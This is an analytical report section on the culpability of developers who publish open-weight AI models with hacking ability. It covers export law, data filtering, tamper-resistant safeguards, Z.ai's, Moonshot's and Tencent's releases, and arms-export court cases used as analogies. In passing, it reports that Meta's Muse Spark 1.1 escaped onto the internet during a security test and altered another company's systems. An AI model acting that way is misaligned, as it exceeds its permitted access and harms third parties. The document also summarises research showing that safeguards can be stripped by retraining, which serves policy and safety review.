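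The operator's controls need not be perfect, but it should know how often they fail. It could hire testers to buy access from unofficial resellers, log in with borrowed passwords and open new accounts after a ban, then publish how many of these attempts it caught and how long that took. The State Department publishes the unfavourable results of Blue Lantern, its program for checking the end use of exported arms, every year, and few people conclude from them that the checks should stop.

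### When weak control is culpable

Weak controls do not by themselves make an operator an accomplice, because they prove neither purpose nor knowledge. Poor screening is more likely to support a negligence claim.

US export rules set a more exact standard for what a supplier should find out. Under the Commerce Department's guidance, exporters generally need not investigate what customers tell them unless there are warning signs, in which case they must ask questions. The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

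Commerce has applied this reasoning to AI before. In a January 2025 rule, it warned American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights. If the customer unlawfully sent the weights abroad, the cloud company might have aided and abetted the violation, so it should ask about the customer's plans, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but asking is still sensible and takes little effort.

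By this standard, an operator that offers an ordinary chatbot without checking users' passports has done nothing wrong, because the checks would exclude many honest people and prevent little serious harm. An operator that offers expert hacking help to anyone with an email address is careless, because it could have restricted that function with only a modest burden. It becomes more than careless if it sees that an account has all the signs of illicit resale and raises the account's spending limit anyway. If it deletes its logs to avoid learning who the reseller's customers are, a court could treat it as knowing what it would have learned from them. Continuing to serve a customer after confirming the misuse is worse still.

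An operator that claims to control end use without having tested its controls is also culpable because others may rely on that claim. Governments may approve a release because of it, and other companies may connect the model to their own systems. If the controls then fail, the operator has exposed people to a danger it had told them it was managing.

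## Reducing risk before weights become public

Tse and colleagues adapted their framework from an earlier one for AI models in general, which relied on three controls for moderately dangerous models: identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. All three work only when users reach the model through the developer, so none works once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model has to reduce the danger before release or build the protection into the model.

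United States export law is generally most lenient toward releases that nobody can supervise or reverse.

### The exclusion for published material

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use exports, generally do not cover published technology and software. Material counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a library or an open website, and is free to pass it on. The exclusion lets scientists publish papers and programmers share code without asking permission.

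Suppose the government requires a licence to send a certain model abroad, and a foreign laboratory asks the developer for a copy. The developer needs the licence to send the weights privately, so officials can ask who runs the laboratory. But the developer can post the same weights on a public website without a licence, and the laboratory or anyone else can then download them immediately.

The exclusion can also penalise cautious developers. Letting vetted users download the weights does not count as publication, because they must promise not to pass the weights on. Sending weights to a foreign security company for testing before release does not count either. A developer that releases a model in stages might therefore need a licence for the early stages but not for the final public release. The problem is mostly theoretical while no general rule requires a licence for weights, but the June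 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Commerce can impose such a requirement overnight.

Commerce has made exceptions to the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software and, since 2020, has controlled files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a gun. A model that can break into computers by itself resembles the gun file in that the user only has to run it, but the file has only one function, while the model can also write letters and fix software. A separate rule restricts Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes, even with items the regulations do not otherwise cover. It generally applies only to people who know they are supporting such a programme, so it would rarely apply to someone who publishes a model for strangers to use.

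### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States came closest to licensing weights in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. The Commerce Department created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, more than any known open model had used at the time. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries.

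The rule did not cover published weights or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have freed some closed models from control. Commerce reasoned that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. They are still weaker, but now trail by only months.

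In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips formally deleted the classification for weights. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but no such rule was known as of early December.

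American rules would do little to constrain the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. China proposed its own controls in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. A capable open model could arguably count as such a tool, in which case the draft's effect on open releases would depend on whether posting weights publicly counts as exporting them.

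### The free-expression argument

The main argument for keeping the exclusion is that licensing publication lets the government decide in advance what people may say, which American courts almost never allow. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and officials told him he needed an export licence. An appeals court panel ruled in his favour in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

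Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could reason the same way about a model that carries out attacks.

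Defenders of the exclusion can reply that researchers publish weights so that others can check their work, and that a licensing office could easily favour some publishers over others. Both are good reasons to keep any control narrow. A rule for models found in testing to have a specific, highly dangerous ability would be easier to defend than one based on size. Even if the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring a licence, a release may still be unwise, and the developer may still deserve blame for it.

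### Use restrictions in licences

Developers can publish weights under a licence that forbids particular uses, such as writing malware. A user who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model, and the developer can sue, though it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the nearly 650,000 with a licence, 12.1% had one that restricted how people could use the model, while 61.5% had a standard open-source licence. Several leading developers impose no such restrictions. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 under an adapted MIT licence whose only added condition is that very large commercial users must display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

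Tse and colleagues note that licence restrictions often disappear when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version. The restrictions are also hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a program contains a licensed component, but it can't detect what a private user does with it.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use and espionage, called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. The report did not establish that the army had put the tool into service, so it is better evidence of a broken licence than of harm. Within days, Meta made an exception to its ban for US defence agencies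 and their contractors, who generally obey licences.

Restrictions give companies and hosting sites a reason to refuse some uses. They are also modest evidence that the developer did not want misuse, much as Cox's warnings to its subscribers were. But a clause against malware also suggests that somebody expected malware, so restrictions do not show that the developer was unaware of the danger.

### Filtering the training data

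A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by using software to scan the training documents and remove those on, say, enhancing viruses before training. Users can still train the model on the missing material later, but they have to find it and pay for the training, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. They cite experiments in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards, and did not become worse at unrelated tasks. One of these studies, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), used models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*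 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, says it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example.

Researchers report that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and works poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity or against very narrow topics. The details of the filter also matter, since one applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Another method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but removed many harmless documents. Developers may discover a filtering mistake only after a long and expensive training run.

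Hacking is a particularly difficult case because a programmer who can repair a memory error usually understands how to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information a user supplies, such as a manual on breaking into a certain type of router.

Developers have to filter the documents used in the first phase of training and also carefully choose the tasks used later, in post-training. In that phase, a model may practise tasks and receive rewards for success. It can learn to attack software this way even if the documents it was trained on included no hacking manuals.

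### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If a model already has a dangerous ability, its developer can try to make the safeguards hard to remove. In tamper-resistant training, researchers repeatedly simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights to make that retraining less effective. "Unlearning" methods are meant to erase particular knowledge, but they often only hide it. A newer approach concentrates dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer leaves out of the release. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. Other proposals would encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

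Determined users have so far overcome most safeguards of this kind, and Casper and colleagues conclude that the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. The developer cannot strengthen published copies as attackers' methods improve, so a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove at release may cost $1,000 to remove two years later.

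Some developers also publish a separate model that screens requests and answers. Anyone can switch it off, but it helps honest companies avoid accidents, and it may deter people who are only mildly tempted to misuse the model.

### Vetted download and staged release

Letting only vetted users download the weights protects them only until someone leaks a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its original Llama model only to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. A developer can put a hidden mark in each copy to help trace who leaked it, although a skilled user may be able to remove the mark. Vetted download is more promising with ten recipients than with thousands.

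A developer that intends to publish a model's weights eventually can release the model in stages, with the weights last. It can then watch how people misuse the API version and change its plans before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, but the model was weak by today's standards, and outsiders had published one of similar size before OpenAI released the largest version.

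Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may move the risk elsewhere. People who cannot download a good model, and have no supervised alternative, may turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or unofficial copies that nobody audits. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, so downloading a model is often the most practical way for other countries to control their own AI. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited AI tools.

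These examples show that people get around restrictions, but the restrictions may still reduce misuse overall. The objection is also much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay or a filter on training data, since the public still gets an open model in both of those cases.

### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights until 28 August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

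Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, still calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting flaws. Z.ai's own tests show the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

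| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 |

During the delay, selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Z.ai used a form of tiered access, reserving sensitive exploit functions for these partners, and added safeguards to refuse malicious requests. It had reason to work on safeguards because CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed users to develop exploits. Paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API, according to The Batch. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while still withholding those of the full model.

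The company published its benchmark scores and a ledger of 2,436 flaws the model had found in 269 software projects. It does not appear to have published the results of the safety evaluation. The model card does not include them or describe what the partners tested and what Z.ai changed in response. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights once its evaluations were complete, but they cite only the company's statement of 14 August. Z.ai made that statement at the start of the delay, before it could report the results of the evaluation.

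By 6 September the model card showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, although some will have been automated or repeated. Outsiders have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks unaided. No known test compares the version the partners first received with the one Z.ai published.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with the developers of such models, but his warning could still be right. The Batch suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, because British and American government testers found that the open model Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks. Kimi K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because in Z.ai's tests on the same benchmark GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and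 Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

The announcement also matters for culpability. Two weeks before release, Z.ai said publicly that the model was dangerous enough to delay and acknowledged that it would not be able to control what people did with the weights. Z.ai would find it hard to deny later that it knew of the general danger, though this does not mean it knew of any particular attack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less hacking practice

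Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed data related to hacking from the model's training documents and practice tasks, while keeping general programming data.

On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5% (AsiaOne). Comparing the two versions is good practice because it isolates the effect of the filtering. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded about nine-tenths as often as the other version. It also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. If these figures are right, filtering made the new model less dangerous than it might have been, but publishing it would still give attackers a better tool than Kimi K3.

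K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi website, so filtering hacking material out of the new training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Willison). In joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Anyone can try to train either model on the kind of hacking material that was left out, and Moonshot's comparison does not show how much of the 9.5-point reduction would remain afterwards.

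Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard apparently compares its models with the best in existence, including closed ones. A model could then meet the standard even if it were much better at hacking than anything criminals can already download, because another company had built a stronger model and kept it behind safeguards. A standard based on the best open model would be stricter.

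Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced the model, nobody outside the company could check the figures it reported. No independent test of the model's hacking ability is known.

### Hy4: defensive data only

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, introduced the AI model Hy4 on 4 November. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive material and filtered out content on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission).

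Filtering this broadly makes the model less useful to defenders. Security teams use reverse engineering to study malware and penetration testing to find weaknesses before criminals do. Even with the filtering, Hy4 learned to find flaws and help fix them, so it may be useful for the first step of an attack.

Tencent's own safety staff tested Hy4 and found no sign that it increased the risk of people using it to hack software, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). They also concluded that it would not make harmful biological experiments much easier. In its announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards, which describe a model and its testing, "in the coming days". On 18 November it released the weights of a smaller model, Hy4 flash, two days after launching it, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights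 for local deployment* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Tencent has also released the main model's weights.

Tencent's conclusion is more reassuring than Moonshot's but has weaker evidence behind it. Moonshot gave two scores that let readers judge how much the filtering achieved. Tencent is not known to have published a comparison with an unfiltered version, or to have tested whether retraining would restore the missing skills. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) describes an open-source preview that Tencent released in August, and it is unclear whether Tencent applied the same filter to that version. If it did not, anyone who wants the unfiltered model may already have it.

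### What a two-week delay can achieve

A delay by itself reduces risk only a little. In the earlier invented example, the release added one successful attack in the six months before an equally capable model appeared. If the developer publishes two weeks later and the other model still arrives on the same date, the release adds about 0.92 attacks.

If defenders use the delay to make repairs that lower attackers' success rate with the model from 3% to 2.5%, as in the earlier variation, the same release adds only about 0.46 attacks. A short delay can therefore lower the risk mainly by giving defenders a head start, provided that it leads to repairs that people install.

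Two weeks is short for that purpose. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing details. Around the launch, 53 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's ledger were public and the other 2,383 were still under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Some of the embargoed flaws may already have been fixed, but once the weights were out, anyone could use the same model to search the same software for the rest. Z.ai reportedly found the flaws with security teams in China, but it released the weights worldwide. The delay helped a hospital in Peru, for example, only if someone fixed the software it uses.

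Several pieces of evidence would show whether the delay lowered the risk:

- how many of the embargoed flaws software makers had fixed by 28 August, and how many users had installed the fixes
- how the first and final versions of the model performed on hacking tests after malicious retraining
- whether Z.ai had decided in advance which results would make it wait longer
- whether attackers who later used GLM-5.3 relied on flaws that the partners had already found

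If few flaws had been fixed and the retrained versions performed equally well, the two-week delay only postponed the danger. The ledger may eventually help answer the first question, but Z.ai would have to publish its evaluation to answer the next two. The evidence so far shows that some defenders got a head start of unknown value, but not that the published weights became less useful to attackers. A developer that wants a delay to reduce risk should tie the release to the progress of repairs instead of a fixed date.

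## Judging whether the prior assessment was adequate

A developer accused of assisting misuse will usually point to the assessment it made before release, and somebody then has to judge whether that assessment deserves any weight. No court is known to have done this for an AI model, but British and Dutch judges have reviewed how ministers assessed arms exports. The judges mostly left the final decision to the ministers and examined how the ministers had reached it. An outside reviewer of a model release can realistically do the same.

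### Campaign Against Arms Trade: the empty box

A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in 2015, and Britain kept licensing sales of military equipment to Saudi Arabia. The EU's clear-risk test still applied to British exports. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, argued that the licences were unlawful. It lost in the High Court in 2017 and appealed.

Officials had put a lot of work into the question. They logged reports of suspicious air strikes, including the bombing of a funeral in Sana'a that killed 132 people by the UN's count. They had information that campaigners could not get. Britain also trained Saudi forces and advised a Saudi team that investigated strikes. The log originally had a box for recording whether each incident had broken humanitarian law. Officials never filled it in for any incident and later removed it, and no document explained why.

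The government's lawyers argued that an exporting state is not a court, that outsiders can seldom establish what happened in somebody else's war, and that what mattered was how Saudi Arabia would behave in future. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2019) accepts that British efforts to prevent violations were "genuine and extensive". But the judges held that it was irrational, and therefore unlawful, not even to try to assess whether the coalition had already committed violations. Ministers had to attempt this where they could, though they did not have to reach a conclusion about every incident. Without trying, they could not know whether the training was working, so they had no rational basis for relying on it.

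The judges told ministers to decide again but did not stop the sales. *Exporting Arms and Criterion 2c* (Baig, 2020) reports that the trade secretary told Parliament in July 2020 that she had made the new decision. She concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents and resumed licensing. A second legal challenge failed in 2023. Correcting a faulty assessment may therefore leave the decision unchanged.

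An AI developer makes the same mistake if it logs every report of misuse of its last model but never works out whether the safeguards failed. If it then uses similar safeguards for the next model, it is relying on protection it chose not to check. A developer that publishes weights will hear of only some misuse and can't fully investigate all of it, but it can investigate the best-documented cases.

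### The Dutch minister's criterion

A regional warehouse in the Netherlands supplies F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel and other countries. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that a general licence issued in 2016 covered these deliveries indefinitely, with no separate licence for each one. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, the trade minister reconsidered the licence and let the deliveries continue.

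Three organisations sued and lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeal court found a clear risk that Israel might use its F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law. The court gave the government seven days to stop the exports, according to *The Netherlands has to stop the export of F-35 fighter jet parts*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak).

The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that judgment on 3 October 2025 because the appeal court had itself decided whether there was a clear risk of serious violations, which was for the minister to decide. It held that the minister had not been obliged to reassess the licence when circumstances changed but, having chosen to, had to consider that question and could not keep the licence in use if there was a clear risk. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to decide, and the ban on exports to Israel stayed in place in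 the meantime.

The minister had originally asked instead whether foreign policy and security considerations as a whole stood in the way of further deliveries. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that wider foreign policy interests have no place in such a reassessment. It then kept the ban. According to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold*, ministers thought the ceasefire of 10 October was too recent to judge and promised to look again within six months.

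A developer can also answer the wrong question. Suppose its policy is not to publish a model that gives untrained people substantial help with biological weapons, and its tests suggest that a new model might do so. Pointing out that publication would help domestic companies compete does not satisfy that policy. If the developer wants such benefits to count, it should put them in the policy before it sees the test results.

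The 2016 licence also resembles an open release because a single decision, made in calmer times, authorised an unlimited series of deliveries. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, an academic article on the ruling, treats the validity of such open-ended licences as one of the fundamental questions the case raised. The Dutch government could amend its licence, but a developer cannot amend a release once it has published the weights, so the developer's first assessment has to be more thorough.

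### Al-Haq: a clear risk and an exemption

British ministers faced the same problem with the same aircraft in September 2024, when they suspended export licences for Israel but exempted F-35 parts. The exemption did not cover parts the government could identify as going to Israel. The foreign secretary had advised that a clear risk of serious violations was "the only conclusion available to him". The defence secretary had advised that suspending licences for the other parts would disrupt the whole F-35 fleet and have a "profound impact on international peace and security". Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

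In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Males and Steyn (2025) refused to let the case proceed. They would not decide whether the exemption broke the Arms Trade Treaty or the Geneva Conventions, because the relevant provisions are not part of domestic law and the decision concerned national defence, for which ministers answer to Parliament. They did review the ministers' reasoning, and held that it was rational. In November 2025 Dingemans (2025), with two other judges agreeing, refused permission to appeal in the same case. The ministers had openly made an exception to their own export criteria, as the criteria allowed, so a court had no policy to test the decision against.

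Under the Dutch ruling, no other interest can justify keeping a licence once the minister finds a clear risk on reassessment, whereas a British minister who finds the same risk can keep the licence in place by announcing an exception to Parliament.

Al-Haq also complained that ministers had described in detail what a suspension would do to the F-35 programme, but had never estimated how likely or how grave the violations in Gaza would be if supply continued. Males and Steyn acknowledged that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate. They accepted that ministers could rationally decide without one, because no plausible estimate would have changed the ministers' decision.

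That shortcut can be legitimate, but only for someone who has set an upper limit on the harm. If a policy will save 1,000 lives and could kill at most 50 people, nobody needs to find out whether it will kill 10 or 40. The British ministers are not known to have set any such limit. A developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic cannot use the shortcut, because the upper limit is millions of deaths.

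A developer also cannot claim the deference that the judges showed the government, because it has neither a government's access to intelligence nor its accountability to voters. Judges in such cases ask whether ministers could rationally have acted as they did, which is a much lower standard than an outside reviewer should apply. Their refusal to intervene therefore does not mean that they thought the assessment was good.

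### The spares pool and open weights

The reason for the British exemption makes this case the closest parallel in the arms trade to an open release. Eight partner countries build the F-35, and Britain supplies more components than any of them except the United States. It is the only supplier of many critical ones, including ejection seats. Some British parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and others go into the Global Spares Pool, which supplies all the countries that fly the aircraft. These include Israel, which is a customer of the programme, not a partner.

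Al-Haq suggested that Britain could tell the pool's operators not to give British parts to Israel. The official responsible for the programme replied that no partner can issue such an instruction alone, because any change requires consensus. Even the lawyer appointed to argue Al-Haq's side in the secret hearing agreed. Informal talks since early 2024 had made no progress. Males and Steyn concluded that Britain had a "blunt choice" between accepting that some of its parts would reach Israel and leaving the programme.

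A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces the same choice between supplying everyone, including people it would never knowingly supply, and supplying no one. In both cases the supplier can sincerely say that it does not want to help the wrongdoer and that excluding him would hurt many others.

But Britain put itself in this position by helping to set up a shared programme and accepting rules that gave no partner a veto over who received its parts. It needed a veto only later, but it needed to consider before signing what would happen if a customer started committing war crimes. Similarly, a developer that says "we cannot exclude anyone" is describing the result of its own choice to publish, which makes this a poor excuse for what follows. Because it cannot exclude anyone, it should assess the release as if the worst likely user were certain to get the model.

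Even with the exemption, Britain stopped supplying parts that it could identify as bound for Israel. A developer whose weights are already public can likewise still refuse to sell API access, technical support or a customised version to someone it knows to be a criminal, even though that person can download the basic model.

The Dutch experience shows how little such a measure may achieve. PAX, one of the organisations that sued, celebrates the ban in *Crucial victory* but claims only that no Dutch parts have gone "directly" to Israel since February 2024. Members of parliament asked whether countries supplied from or through the Netherlands should also refrain from passing the parts on to Israel. The government said no, because the ruling did not cover exports to other countries.

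The parallel fails in several ways, and most of them make open weights the harder case:

- The pool has an owner. The US government holds legal title to the spares, and the partners could agree to exclude a country. Nobody owns the copies of a published model in any useful sense, and no agreement among developers would reach the people who hold them.
- Its members are known. Britain knew exactly which user worried it and had studied that user's conduct for months. An open-weight developer has no such knowledge, which weakens the case for calling it an accomplice but also makes the danger harder to reduce.
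- Parts wear out. If Britain stopped supplying ejection seats, the pool would eventually run short, so Britain's contribution continues only for as long as it chooses. A developer makes its contribution once, and the copies last.
- Ministers invoked the defence of Britain and its allies. Few developers can point to a benefit of that kind, although a model that helps to protect hospitals and power stations might offer something similar.

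Parts can leak from a pool even when it has an owner. The Dutch government's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026) is a letter to parliament responding to a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts.

### What AI laws require before release

Governments have started to require developers to assess the most advanced AI models before releasing them. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

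| Rules | Main duty before release | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate systemic risks | Exempt from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
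| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Covered | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US federal review | Submit the model voluntarily for testing | Reportedly left out | Operating, with few published details |

The European rules are the most demanding. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and reduce any risks this reveals. A code of practice that independent experts gave the European Commission in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, with the test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must normally involve independent evaluators too. The code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign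 it, but the Act still binds Meta.

The Act only partly exempts open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence need not supply certain technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which include the strongest open models, but a weaker model can qualify without any test of whether it is dangerous. The Commission's guidelines also exclude some other models, such as those whose licences forbid commercial use. Under the code, developers should also make safeguards robust against retraining, taking into account how they will release the model. This is difficult for anyone planning to publish weights.

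California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which fits an open release. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that its own assessment found dangerous, as long as the developer reports honestly.

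New York's legislature originally passed a bill that prohibited releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a threshold similar to those used in arms export control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition, leaving a law that relies on disclosure and is closer to California's.

The federal review is the hardest to describe because the government has published little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. He wrote in August, before the White House reached a broader accord with leading AI companies in September. He calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company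 that declines to take part risks export controls.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He thinks it would make no sense to exempt the newer model from the scrutiny its predecessor would face just because its weights are published.

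Critics of including open models object that testing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. A better answer is that a government could test what an open model can do without its safeguards. MacCarthy is more persuasive about enforcement. He points out that most people get models from a few hosting sites and cloud companies, which a US ban could reach, although it would do less to stop determined criminals or users abroad.

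None of these rules sets a level of danger above which a developer may not publish a model. A developer could comply with all of them and still release a model recklessly. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, so a reviewer needs standards beyond the legal minimum.

### A checklist for reviewers

The export cases and the AI laws together suggest six things to check, each with a typical sign of failure that an outsider can look for.

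| Check | What a reviewer should see | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Done before the decision | Dated results that reached the people who approved the release | The company fixed the release date first, or tests finished after publication |
| Worst case tested | Results for a version that skilled testers retrained to remove its refusals and gave useful tools | The report covers only how often the published version refuses |
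| Past misuse examined | Conclusions about how people misused earlier models and which safeguards failed | A long list of incidents with no conclusions |
| Independent review | Outsiders with enough access and time, who may publish their disagreement | The reviewers saw only a summary, or the company chose which findings to release |
| Power to stop release | A named person or committee able to say no, and thresholds set before testing | Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the release |
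| Reasons recorded | A document that compares the results with the threshold and answers objections | The company announces that the model passed and gives no reasons |

These failures are not equally serious. A reviewer might forgive an honest assessment that had one minor test still running on the day of release. For an open release, failing to test the worst case is close to disqualifying. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did well on this point. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 raises doubts about the first and fifth checks, since the company named the publication date on the same day it announced the delay.

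The records matter because an outsider can't infer good reasoning from a good outcome. Even after the Dutch government decided to keep its export ban, members of parliament wanted to do their job of checking the government. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, they asked for the assessment itself, criterion by criterion, and "not only the outcome".

Developers can reasonably object that a full report on how a model helps with pathogens would itself be dangerous to publish. British courts deal with a similar problem by hearing part of the case in secret. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue against the government on the other side's behalf. A developer could let an outside expert read everything, ask them to look for weaknesses, and let them state publicly whether the conclusion follows from the results. This is less open than publication,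 and it only works if the developer chooses someone independent.

Cost is a better objection. A university group releasing a small model for translating Welsh can't afford months of outside testing and doesn't need it. The group might instead write two pages explaining why the model has no dangerous abilities beyond those of older public models, and ask a colleague at another institution to check the explanation. Assessment should be more thorough when a model can do more and when its release is harder to reverse. Because releasing open weights is harder to reverse, a leading open-weight model should get at least as much scrutiny as a closed one of similar ability.

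### Assessment as defence and as evidence

As a rough rule, an honest assessment protects a developer, while one that finds grave danger and that the developer ignores proves that the developer knew of the danger. Both parts of this rule need qualifying.

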